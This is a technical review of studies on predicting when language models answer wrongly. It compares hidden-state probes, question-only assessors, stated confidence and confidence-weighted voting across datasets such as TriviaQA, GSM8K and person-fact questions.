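Here ‖w‖ is the length of w. If hidden states had only two numbers and the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the direction would be (2, 0), and a question with the state (2.5, 4) would score 0.5. The state's second number doesn't affect the score because the two averages have the same second number. Subtracting the midpoint changes every score by the same amount, so it affects the choice of threshold but not AUROC.

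The researchers used 10,000 TriviaQA questions to choose a layer for each model and trained the probe on others. They then tested it on five further datasets without retraining:

- Cities: which country a city such as Hungerford is in.
- Notable people: the year in which somebody was born.
- Medals: which country won gold in a given event at a given Olympics.
- Arithmetic: sums such as 5 plus 2.
- GSM8K: school mathematics problems in words.

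For comparison, they trained assessors on the same TriviaQA results. The assessors' input was an OpenAI model's embedding of the question, a list of 3,072 numbers that contains no information about the model being tested. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the six models and the range of the probe's margin over the assessor.

| Test questions | Probe | Assessor | Margin, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
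| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | −0.055 to +0.067 |
| Notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | +0.057 to +0.125 |
| Cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | +0.069 to +0.216 |
| Medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | −0.036 to +0.202 |
| Arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | +0.289 to +0.510 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | −0.074 to +0.020 |

(The margins come from the study's table of results. Its text gives somewhat different ranges, which do not match the table.)

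On TriviaQA, the assessor did better for five of the six models, by about 0.05 each time. On birth years and cities, the probe did better for every model. On medals, the probe did better by 0.202 for Llama 3.3 70B but by only 0.007 for Mistral 7B, and the assessor did better for Qwen 2.5 7B. On GSM8K, neither was much better than chance.

The researchers also asked each model how confident it was that it could answer the question. This stated confidence usually predicted errors poorly. The one large exception was Llama 3.3 70B on arithmetic, where stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.91, higher than the probe's 0.84.

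The probe's rankings transferred better than its thresholds. When the researchers set a threshold on TriviaQA and used it to classify answers to questions about cities as right or wrong, average accuracy was 62%, compared with 78% for a probe trained on cities. For Ministral 8B, accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing, although the AUROC was 0.84. The scores for cities had evidently shifted as a group while keeping much of their order. Anyone using the probe on a new subject would therefore need some graded answers from that subject to set the threshold.

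The failure on GSM8K was different because the probes' ranking of answers did not transfer either. The hidden states did contain information about errors on these problems, since probes trained on GSM8K itself classified 65% to 67% of cases correctly, compared with 50% for the trivia probes. But that information lay along a different direction from the one the trivia probes had learned.

### What the trivia probe may have learned

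This probe is never given an answer, so its success on cities and birth years can't show that the model judged one, but it does show that the probe learned more than a list of topics and their failure rates. Training on as few as 160 TriviaQA questions gave robust results, and 2,560 were enough to match the full training set of about 48,500. It would be hard to learn separate failure rates for many subjects from 160 questions, while a single property that varies within every subject could be learned from much less data.

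The score may reflect how familiar the model is with the person or place in the question. Among the people whose birth years Mistral 7B got right, questions about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. Among its errors, one of the highest scores was for A. A. Milne, whose birth year it gave as 1892 instead of 1882. A score based on familiarity would be high for Milne whichever year the model gave. Research on features inside networks that respond to known entities is also relevant to this explanation.

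The pattern across datasets partly supports the idea that the probe detects whether the model recognises a person or place. Questions about cities and birth years depend on knowing one named place or person, and the probe transferred well to both. It did worse on medal questions, which name a sport and a year that are not obscure, and on GSM8K, whose problems are about everyday things such as clips sold to friends. Its success on arithmetic is harder to explain, since a sum contains no person or place to recognise. Large numbers may be unfamiliar in a similar way, or the probe may also detect how hard a question looks. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) predictor also ranked arithmetic problems well after training only on trivia.

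The probe also predicted when a model would decline to answer. Some models replied "I don't know" despite instructions to give an answer, and these questions had lower scores than those the models answered incorrectly. The researchers counted such replies as errors, so some of the AUROC may come from predicting that the model will decline. This is less useful than predicting a wrong answer, because a user can already see that the model has declined.

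The researchers also trained probes on the other datasets, and those probes often transferred badly. They compared the probes' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. The directions from the smaller datasets were mostly close to right angles with one another. The exceptions were the directions for cities and notable people, which were closer to each other and to the TriviaQA direction. The researchers suggested that some probes had learned cues specific to their dataset, and that TriviaQA gave better results because its variety leaves fewer such cues. A probe's failure on new subjects may therefore reflect narrow training data as much as any limit of the model.

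### Whether the advantage is private

The results in *No Answer Needed* support a weaker claim than the paper makes. The paper presents the probe's advantage over the assessor as evidence of a signal that is intrinsic to the model and absent from the question's meaning, but the two differ in more than their access to the model.

The assessor in the table is a logistic regression, which can give each of the 3,072 numbers its own weight to fit the training data as closely as possible. The probe's direction comes directly from two averages, so it has less freedom to pick up quirks of TriviaQA. The researchers also tried a still more flexible assessor built from decision trees. Its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.86, well above both the probe and the simpler assessor. On the three new factual datasets, it did worse than the simpler assessor:

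| Test questions | Simpler assessor | Tree-based assessor |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Notable people | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Cities | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Medals | 0.61 | 0.55 |

Both assessors had the same input, so access to the model can't explain why their results differed. Greater flexibility helped on familiar questions but hurt on new ones. The probe's simplicity may likewise explain part of its advantage on new subjects. Applying the difference of averages to the OpenAI embeddings would show how much.

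Another language model's hidden states are a stronger outside comparison than an embedding. Ashuach and colleagues found that such states often predicted a model's errors about as well as the model's own did, at least when the test included questions on which the two models agreed. If a direction learned from trivia questions in Qwen's states predicted Llama's errors on cities as well as one from Llama's own states, the signal that transfers between subjects would also be available outside Llama.

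### Success from shared difficulty

A question signal can transfer fully to a new subject if the same property makes questions hard in both. Suppose a model correctly answers 90 of 100 questions about famous battles and 30 of 100 about obscure ones, and has the same two success rates for famous and obscure composers. A probe trained on battles that detects only fame has an AUROC of 0.81 on battles, as in the earlier two-topic example. It also scores 0.81 on composers, where a memorised list of battle topics would score 0.5.

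A transfer test can rule out topic recognition only if it changes the topics. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) trained error detectors on answers in English and tested them on answers in Arabic, and the reverse. They used 772 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions, with an Arabic translation of each. All six models' detectors did worse in the other language, but for most models some of the signal carried over, so it did not depend entirely on the language. However, the topics and their difficulty were the same in both versions, so a topic signal could have carried over too.

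Seo and colleagues used domain-separated ParaRel, which does change the topics but leaves the same ambiguity about difficulty. The probe's AUROC of 0.70 on new domains could come from familiarity, from the probe detecting failed retrievals, or from both.

### Failure for reasons other than topic

Failure to transfer is also hard to interpret. A model might check a date by recalling related facts and check a sum by repeating the calculation. If the results of the two checks appear in different parts of the hidden state, a probe trained on dates will fail on sums even though the model assesses its answers in both cases. The skill-specific representations that Orgad and colleagues describe would produce this pattern, but so would probes that had each learned the cues of a single dataset.

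A predictor can also fail when the form of the task changes. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers on the activity of individual neurons in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The classifiers' average AUROC was 0.783 on the domain they were trained on and 0.563 on other domains. The paper concludes that errors in different domains involve different groups of neurons.

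However, their six domains also involve different tasks. In the general domain, the model answers trivia questions, while in the legal one it identifies a court's holding. In the financial domain, it labels the sentiment of a phrase, and in the code domain it looks for security flaws. A classifier could exploit a model's habits in one task. For example, if a model labels too many phrases "positive", its errors will be more common under that label, but learning this pattern won't help a classifier predict errors on trivia. To isolate the effect of the domain, researchers would have to ask the same kind of question about law, finance and science.

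The code domain also lowers the average. Classifiers trained and tested on code reached only 0.585, so they performed poorly even without a change of domain, and code is the source or the target in a third of the transfers. The choice of different neurons in different domains also does not prove that the mechanisms differ. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained a classifier on the same domain with a new random seed, the two versions shared on average only 47% of their combined neurons.

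Other recent results also suggest that a probe's performance depends on the details of the task. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained two kinds of probe on two question-answering datasets and tested them on a third. Both did poorly, and the researchers thought this was likely due to differences in answer format and type of error. Changing only the prompt does not always make a probe fail. *HACK* (2025) studied errors that models make despite knowing the answer. When its probes were trained under one prompt setting and tested under another, their performance fell by less than 5%.

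A probe can transfer poorly between two datasets even when both contain the same task. *Grounding Probes* (2026) used hidden states from an observer, a model that reads text written by another model, to detect statements that a source document does not support. Probes trained on one collection of texts had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering in a second collection, but only 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries, although their training data had included summaries. The question-answering results also show that a signal can carry over to new data without access to the hidden states of the model that made the errors, since the probes used only the observer's states.

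A stricter test would change the subject and also choose questions as Servedio and colleagues did. Researchers could train a probe on answers about battles and test it on answers about composers, keeping the question format the same and using only questions that the model gets right about half the time. Familiarity and difficulty would then help the probe very little. If it still ranked correct answers above wrong ones, it would be responding to something about the answers that holds across both subjects.

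## Comparing several answers to the same question

Suppose a model answers the battle question ten times and gives the right year, 1441, in four attempts. A monitor that uses only the topic or the question gives all ten attempts the same score. If a monitor reliably scores the four correct attempts above the six wrong ones, it must be using something that differs between attempts.

This design separates the mechanisms more directly than the others do. Fixing the question holds constant every property that makes it risky, including any that nobody has thought of, so researchers don't have to measure them. Matching questions by difficulty, as *Confidence Comes from Experience* did, is a weaker control because two equally difficult questions may still differ in how familiar their subjects are. However, the design leaves out questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, since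 they don't provide both a right and a wrong answer to compare.

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, introduced the measure called within-question discrimination:

within-question discrimination = same-question pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all same-question pairs of a correct and a wrong answer

A question with 15 correct and 15 wrong answers contributes 225 pairs, while one with 29 correct and one wrong contributes 29. The measure therefore gives most weight to questions the model answers correctly about half the time. As printed, the formula gives no credit for ties, so a signal that depends only on the question, and therefore scores every answer the same, would get 0 instead of 0.5. Taubenfeld and colleagues probably gave ties half credit in practice, because a confidence rating with only two possible values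 must produce many ties, yet it scored 52.2%.

### How a pooled score hides the failure

Suppose a model answers 100 questions ten times each. It gets nine of the ten answers right on each of 50 easy questions, and one of the ten right on each of 50 hard questions. A monitor gives every answer to an easy question a score of 0.95 and every answer to a hard question a score of 0.05. There are 500 correct answers and 500 wrong ones, which make 250,000 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

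| Correct answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Credit per pair | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | Hard question | 450 × 450 = 202,500 | 1 | 202,500 |
| Easy question | Easy question | 450 × 50 = 22,500 | ½ (tie) | 11,250 |
| Hard question | Hard question | 50 × 450 = 22,500 | ½ (tie) | 11,250 |
| Hard question | Easy question | 50 × 50 = 2,500 | 0 | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is 225,000 / 250,000 = 0.90, but the within-question AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level. Each question has 9 × 1 = 9 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, so only 900 of the 250,000 pairs compare answers to the same question, and failing to rank those pairs barely affects the pooled figure.

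A monitor that always scores correct answers above wrong answers to the same question can have almost the same pooled AUROC. Suppose it gives each question a slightly different base score, with every easy question above every hard one, and adds a bonus smaller than the gaps between base scores to each correct answer. It then ranks all 900 same-question pairs correctly, but the pooled AUROC rises only from 0.900 to 0.902.

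Bulut found a large gap between the two measures in real data. The reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B attempted each of 128 MATH problems 256 times. A probe on the hidden states of the first four tokens of each attempt predicted success with a pooled AUROC of 0.849. When Bulut compared attempts only within the same problem, using the 22 problems with enough successes and failures, the probe's AUROC was 0.496, with an interval of 0.466 to 0.527. It stayed close to chance at every later point tested, up to 512 tokens. A score based only on the success rate of the model's other attempts at the same problem reached 0.981 on the pooled data, so difficulty alone could have produced the probe's pooled result.

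The hidden states did contain a little information about the attempt. After the main results, Bulut subtracted each problem's average state and trained a new probe on what remained. This probe scored 0.556 within problems after 32 tokens (interval 0.522 to 0.588). In another check, most of the early signal came from three of the 22 problems. In two of those, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning.

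*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* measured how concentrated a model's probabilities were on a few next tokens. It tested five models on competition mathematics and difficult science questions, using four measures of certainty. In all 20 combinations of model and measure, certainty was better at ranking questions by the model's success rate than at ranking answers to the same question by correctness. Information about difficulty appeared early in the response, while the weaker information about correctness was more concentrated near the end. For four of the five models, certainty about the final answer's tokens was best at separating right answers from wrong ones.

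### Choosing an answer by weighted vote

A common way to improve a model's accuracy is to sample several answers and take the most frequent one. Taubenfeld and colleagues gave each answer a vote weighted by the model's confidence in it. If answer i has confidence cᵢ, its weight is

weightᵢ = exp(cᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ / T)

The answer with the largest total weight is chosen. The temperature T determines how much differences in confidence matter. When T is very high, all votes count about equally, and when T is close to zero, the most confident response decides the result.

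Suppose the model answers 1437 three times, each with a confidence of 0.6, and 1441 twice, each with a confidence of 0.8. At T = 1, the totals before normalisation are about 5.5 for 1437 and 4.5 for 1441, so the majority answer still wins. At T = 0.2, they are about 60 and 109, so 1441 wins. A question signal would give all five answers equal weight at any temperature, so 1437 would always win.

The researchers tested nine open models from the Gemma 2 (Google), Qwen2.5 (Alibaba) and Mistral families, with 2 to 123 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH, MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Each model produced 30 responses per question, and each response included its reasoning.

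The researchers compared four confidence scores: a yes-or-no rating, a rating from 0 to 100, the probability the model assigned to its response (adjusted for length), and P(True). The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after they rescaled each score to fit the data. The last column compares the ten responses used in a weighted vote with the number a simple majority vote needed for the same accuracy.

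| Confidence score | Calibration error | Within-question discrimination | Responses saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no rating | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Rating from 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Response probability | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The yes-or-no rating had the best calibration but was the least useful for voting, because it can't help choose among 30 answers if the model rates them all "yes".

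A well-calibrated score can also be good for voting, since P(True) had the second-best calibration and saved the most responses. Ranking the four scores by within-question discrimination gave the same order as ranking them by usefulness for voting, although four scores are too few to show that this always holds.

Taubenfeld and colleagues concluded that models can assess their own responses. P(True) did better than chance for every model on every dataset, but often only slightly. On average, the correct response had the higher score in 62.3% of pairs, with results ranging from 53.5% for the largest Qwen model on Big-Bench-Hard to 81.4% for the 22-billion-parameter Mistral model on GSM8K.

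### Ranking short answers from hidden states

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's hidden states rank answers better than its output probabilities do. The study used Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with roughly 1,700 questions about who somebody married, who wrote a book, which label represents a musician and which company makes a product. Each question has a single correct answer that is hard to guess.

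For each question, the researchers took the model's greedy answer and sampled 1,000 more. A language model compared each with the answer key. If the key's answer had not appeared, which happened for 64% of questions on average, they added it to the candidates. They then calculated, for each question, the share of correct–wrong pairs that a score ranked correctly, and averaged these shares. Each distinct answer counted once, however often the model had produced it.

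The internal score came from a linear probe on the hidden state after the model had read the question and a candidate answer. The researchers trained the probe on separate questions that the model mostly answered correctly, pairing its correct answer to each with a wrong one it had sampled. They compared the probe with the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True). The paper calls these three scores "external" because an observer can compute them from the model's output, though they come from the same model.

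The probe ranked answers better than all three output-based scores in each of the 12 combinations of model and question type. On average, it scored 40% higher than P(True), which was always the best of the three. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table gives Gemma's scores.

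| Answer | Correct | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The generation probability ranks the correct answer higher in three pairs, P(True) in five, and the probe in all eight. But a monitor that accepted only answers with a probe score above 0.5 would reject all six answers, including the two correct ones.

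For 7% to 9% of questions, depending on the criterion, the probe scored the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. Gekhman and colleagues describe such answers as knowledge that the model has but can't express.

The practical benefit was much smaller. Orgad and colleagues had used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers, and Gekhman and colleagues did the same with 1,000. Averaged over the three models, the greedy answer was right 21.2% of the time and the probe's choice was right 23.7% of the time. Adding the answer key's answer to the candidates raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%, so one obstacle was that the models rarely generated some correct answers that the probe would have picked. Even without this addition, choosing a correct answer whenever the models had generated one would have given an accuracy of 44.3%.

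### The opening words of an attempt

A signal can also differ between attempts before the model has stated an answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* studied Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs each token through the same 48 layers four times. The model received short lists of facts and rules and had to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown. A probe used the hidden states for the question and the first 48 tokens of reasoning. The main test covered only attempts in which the model had not yet stated an answer.

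Simple facts about the question predicted errors about as well as the probe did across different questions, but they can't distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question. The study's main comparison used 73 pairs of attempts at 43 questions that the probe had not trained on. The probe scored the correct attempt higher in 74% of the pairs.

The table shows this and other within-question results. Some of the analyses were specified before the data was generated, and others were added after the main results were seen.

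| Test | Pairs | Within-question AUROC | 95% interval | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic questions, main comparison | 73 | 0.74 | 0.636 to 0.831 | Before |
| Same set, all pairs | 237 | 0.71 | 0.646 to 0.767 | After |
| Earlier set of logic questions | 209 | 0.68 | 0.602 to 0.755 | After |
| GSM8K | 253 | 0.53 | 0.450 to 0.613 | After |
| Another version of the model, logic questions | 102 | 0.57 | 0.462 to 0.673 | Before |

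The last two intervals include chance, so the result holds for one model on one kind of question. On GSM8K the model made few errors, and the other version often ran out of tokens before answering.

The study also trained classifiers on the question and the same 48 tokens, without the hidden states. The simplest used only the frequencies of words and short strings of letters. It did as well as the probe on the 73 pairs (0.75 against 0.74) and slightly better on all 237 (0.76 against 0.71). DeBERTa, a Microsoft language model fine-tuned for the task, scored 0.72 on the 73 pairs. The probe scored 0.021 higher, with an interval of −0.087 to 0.121.

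A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B did worse, at 0.62. On the earlier set of logic questions, the probe beat DeBERTa by 0.096 across all pairs, but did not clearly beat it on the pairs set aside for testing. Both fine-tuned readers were added after the main results were known, although their settings were fixed before training.

A classifier that counts words and letters can't follow a logical proof, so its success suggests a simpler cue. Another check, made after the result was known, suggests that this cue is haste. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the wrong attempt stated its final answer earlier than the correct one. The probe's AUROC was 0.76 when the wrong attempt answered earlier and 0.52 in the remaining pairs. The model had generally not stated its answer within the 48 tokens, but its opening words may have shown that it was about to answer quickly. A probe that detects this can score attempts at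 the same question differently and predict errors without assessing any answer.

### How often the model gives an answer

A score can also rank answers to one question well by tracking how often the model produces them. Suppose the model gives the correct year, 1441, four times out of ten and six different wrong years once each. A score that counts repetitions ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. If the other six answers are all 1437, the same score ranks the wrong answers higher. On average, such a score does well if the model's most common answer is usually right.

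Gekhman and colleagues provide the most direct control for this, because they compared the probe with the probability of generating each answer and, when choosing among 1,000 samples, with a majority vote. A random sample was right 13.3% of the time, the most frequent answer 22.0%, the most probable answer 22.3% and the probe's choice 23.7%. Frequency therefore accounts for most of the probe's improvement over a random choice, but the probe added 1.7 percentage points.

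The correct answer in each training pair was usually the model's greedy answer, so the probe could have learned to recognise the answers the model favours. But the probe also ranked some answers first even though the model never produced them in 1,000 samples, which is strong evidence that it learned something else as well.

Taubenfeld and colleagues controlled for frequency by comparing their confidence-weighted vote with a majority vote. If confidence depended only on how often an answer appeared among the samples, weighting the votes by it would not change the winner. With a small sample, P(True) might still help by reflecting which answer would be most common in a larger one, but that advantage should shrink as the sample grows. Relative to majority voting, weighted voting improved accuracy by 1.6% with five responses, 1.1% with ten and 0.9% with 30. The remaining gain at 30 responses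 suggests that P(True) contains some information besides frequency.

Even so, P(True) was a poor replacement for counting votes. When the researchers chose the response with the highest P(True) out of ten, accuracy was 4.5% lower than when they took the majority answer.

The looped-model study tested agreement between samples for a different purpose, deciding which answers to withhold. Once all four attempts at a question had finished, the early probe did not measurably improve a predictor that was given the number of attempts that agreed, each answer's length and probability, and some facts about the question. Because the predictor had those other inputs, the result doesn't isolate the effect of agreement. The author ran this comparison after the main results too.

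### How plausible an answer sounds

Right answers may also be easier to pick out because the wrong ones are implausible. Gekhman et al. point out that a random wrong name would often be easy to reject. Gekhman et al. and Taubenfeld et al. therefore used wrong answers that the model itself had generated, which removes the most obvious mismatches.

Comparing several answers to the same question doesn't make the right and wrong answers equally plausible. For example, a reader who had never heard of the Volvo B58 might still guess that Volvo Buses makes it. Gekhman and colleagues removed questions that contained the whole answer, but partial overlaps like this one remained. Servedio and colleagues controlled for plausibility more closely by choosing true and false statements to which the model assigned about equal probability.

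Scoring the same candidates with another model would help show how much of the ranking depends on knowledge specific to the model that answered. Gekhman and colleagues' comparison doesn't test this, because all four of its scores come from the answering model. If a second model with little knowledge of buses scored Volvo Buses just as far above the other candidates, the probe's success on this question would be weak evidence about Gemma's knowledge.

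### How the answer looks

Gekhman and colleagues' questions have the advantage of short answers, which leave less room for phrasing to matter. Phrasing may still have affected the probe's score. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.080, although the researchers counted both as correct. "Volvo Buses" is more specific, so the difference may reflect precision as well as wording.

Long responses contain many more features that could affect a score. In all five models that *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* tested, average certainty was higher for digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation than for ordinary words. A response with more formulas can therefore have a higher average certainty whether or not its answer is right. Hedged phrasing, which Xiao and colleagues suggested as a cue to errors, could also differ between two attempts at the same question.

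Taubenfeld and colleagues asked two doctoral students to review 90 responses for visible signs of low quality. The students didn't know the model's confidence or whether an answer was correct. They found signs of poor reasoning in 67% of the low-confidence responses and 33% of the high-confidence ones. These signs included choosing the nearest option when the model's result was not among those listed, and leaving out a necessary calculation.

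Noticing such problems is part of assessing an answer, so a score that reflects them isn't responding only to style. But the students noticed them from the text alone, without expert knowledge of the subject, and an outside system could do the same. The review also can't show how much of P(True)'s ability to choose correct answers came from detecting these problems.

The strictest test of whether a probe relies on an answer's appearance comes from the looped-model study, which used a probe to choose one of four complete answers. On 39 questions with both right and wrong attempts, the probe chose a right one 34 times, compared with 23 expected by chance. A selector that used only the answer's length and whether it had a proper final line chose a right one 35 times. Most of the sets included an attempt with no readable answer, and avoiding that attempt was often enough to choose correctly.

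The study then resampled until all four attempts had readable answers. On 32 questions, the probe picked a correct answer 27 times and the simple selector 24 times, while random picks would be correct about 21 times. The probe's advantage was 9 percentage points, with an interval from −6 to 25, so the sample was too small to show whether the hidden states held any useful information beyond the answer's outward form.

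## Confident errors on familiar subjects

Researchers can't detect an error by comparing a model's answers to the same question if the model makes that error every time. To study such errors, they sort wrong answers by how they arise, then measure how well a signal detects each kind.

Suppose a model gives the wrong year for a minor battle because it has stored nothing about the battle, and the wrong birthplace for Barack Obama because his name often appeared near "Chicago" in its training text. A monitor that could tell true answers from false ones would catch both errors, but one that only detects missing knowledge would catch only the first, since the model has stored a great deal about Obama.

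### Blocking the subject's name

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 12,293 questions about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. Each question was an unfinished sentence, such as "The name of the father of [person] is", which the models completed with greedy decoding.

The researchers divided the wrong answers into associated errors, which draw heavily on what the model has learned about the person, and unassociated errors, which don't. To tell them apart, they ran the model again while blocking attention to the person's name, so that later tokens could not draw on it. They then measured how far the model's probabilities for the next token had moved, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the original distribution, Q the distribution with the name blocked and M the average of the two,

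JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where KL(P ‖ M) = Σ P log(P / M)

They counted an error as associated if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

One of the paper's illustrations compares Barack Obama with Brenda Johnston, a name the model has no information about. The model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" (he was born in Honolulu), and the same sentence about Johnston with "Portland". Suppose the probability of "Chicago" is 0.8 and falls to 0.1 when Obama's name is blocked. Treating all other cities as one alternative and using base-2 logarithms, the divergence is about 0.40. If the probability of "Portland" is 0.10 with Johnston's name and 0.08 without it, the divergence is less than 0.001. If the average for correct answers were 0.3, "Chicago" would be an associated error and "Portland" an unassociated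 one.

(The paper's example of a correct use of the same association is that Obama studied in Chicago. In fact he studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and taught law in Chicago, so the example is itself a good illustration of an associated error.)

Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, so about 16% of its errors were associated, compared with 14% for Mistral. The threshold is strict, since many correct answers necessarily fall below their own average. Some unassociated errors therefore probably also draw on the person, but less than a typical correct answer does.

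### How the two kinds of error compare with correct answers

Cheang and colleagues started from an earlier account of how models recall facts. The early layers build a representation of the subject at the tokens of its name. Attention in the middle layers carries this information to the last token of the prompt, and the upper layers extract the answer from it.

Associated errors resembled correct answers at each stage. In Llama, the hidden states at the person's name had about the same vector length for associated errors as for correct answers, while those for unassociated errors were about 5% shorter in layers 10 to 15. Information also flowed from the name to the last token about as strongly for associated errors as for correct answers, though the researchers acknowledge that this result follows largely from how they sorted the errors. They treat two other interventions, corrupting the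 hidden states at the name or at the last token, as independent support. The intervention at the name is only partly independent, because a name's hidden states can affect the last token only through attention.

By layer 25, the last-token hidden states for different correct answers had spread apart, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.2. The states for associated errors had spread just as much, while those for unassociated errors stayed closer together, at about 0.5. A probe can therefore find a region typical of unassociated errors, but the states for associated errors lie among those for correct answers.

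The kinds of error also differed in how famous their subjects were. The researchers divided people into three groups by monthly visits to their Wikipedia pages:

| Subjects | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least visited | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Most visited | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Associated errors were much more common for famous people, but even for them, there were more than twice as many unassociated errors. A model can store many facts about a person without storing any about their mother.

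### Detecting each kind

Cheang and colleagues trained probes to detect errors, using 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, then tested them on 200 of each. The table gives AUROCs with 95% intervals over five random splits of the data.

| Signal | Llama: unassociated | Llama: associated | Mistral: unassociated | Mistral: associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on last token | 0.935 (0.923–0.947) | 0.691 (0.660–0.722) | 0.923 (0.913–0.934) | 0.629 (0.610–0.648) |
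| Probe on attention to the name | 0.920 (0.889–0.950) | 0.579 (0.525–0.634) | 0.872 (0.864–0.881) | 0.584 (0.500–0.668) |
| Probe on the name | 0.913 (0.897–0.930) | 0.648 (0.626–0.669) | 0.893 (0.878–0.909) | 0.592 (0.552–0.631) |
| Probability of the answer | 0.860 (0.853–0.867) | 0.488 (0.480–0.495) | 0.894 (0.889–0.899) | 0.457 (0.453–0.461) |
| Wikipedia visits | 0.869 (0.856–0.883) | 0.479 (0.467–0.491) | 0.812 (0.787–0.839) | 0.570 (0.551–0.590) |

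(For Mistral, the paper's main table gives different figures for the name, 0.81 and 0.57, and for Wikipedia visits, 0.84 and 0.52. The pattern is the same with either set.)

Every signal detected unassociated errors much better than associated ones. Wikipedia visits alone, which require no access to the model, reached an AUROC of 0.869 for Llama, so much of this success could come from recognising obscure people. Neither visits nor the answer's probability helped detect Llama's associated errors. Sampling five answers and checking whether they agreed did a little better, with an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.84 for unassociated errors.

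The last-token probe's score of 0.691 on associated errors shows that the hidden states contained information that page visits did not, but that information may not have been an assessment of the answer. The probe could have detected which of the four facts a question asked for, if associated errors are more common for some of them. The sorting may also have helped. Suppose half the correct answers fall below the average divergence, and the associated errors are distributed like the correct answers above it. Ranking answers by divergence alone, with higher values counted as more likely to be wrong, would then place an associated error above a correct answer in 75% of pairs. A probe that could read this reliance on the name from the hidden states would do well even if it detected nothing about whether the answer was true.

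For unassociated errors, a low value of the same score would have to indicate an error, since these errors all lie below the threshold. This may be partly why training on a mixture of both kinds of error reduced the AUROC for unassociated errors from about 0.9 to 0.8.

Fine-tuning had the same problem. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, while still answering those it had got right. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, about the same as for those it had answered correctly (29.5%). When they trained it to refuse questions that had led to associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

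Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, rather than whether the result is true. Their evidence supports this for the states they tested, but their probes appear to have used only states up to the last token of the prompt. At that point the model may have already computed an answer, but it has not yet processed that answer as text it could check.

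### Errors that a model repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sorted errors by whether the model repeats them, and gave their probes both the question and the answer. They called an error self-consistent if the greedy answer was wrong and all 15 further samples matched it in meaning. Two answers matched if a separate language model judged that each implied the other. They called all other errors inconsistent.

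This is a strict definition. If each sample gives the same wrong answer with probability q, all 15 will give it with probability q¹⁵, which is 0.86 when q is 0.99, 0.46 when q is 0.95 and only 0.04 when q is 0.8. A self-consistent error is therefore usually a wrong answer to which the model assigns nearly all its probability.

Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors on TriviaQA, but not fewer self-consistent ones overall. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

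| Model | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama 3B | 2,884 | 23,838 | 11% |
| Llama 8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
| Llama 70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6,531 | 27,987 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4,837 | 18,475 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5,100 | 17,963 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

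Tan and colleagues describe the number of self-consistent errors as stable or slightly rising with model size. On TriviaQA, the number rose steeply among the smallest models and then levelled off or fell. Self-consistent errors still made up a growing share of all errors, so a detector that misses them misses a larger share of errors in larger models. Part of this increase may be because larger models answer more consistently, whether they are right or wrong.

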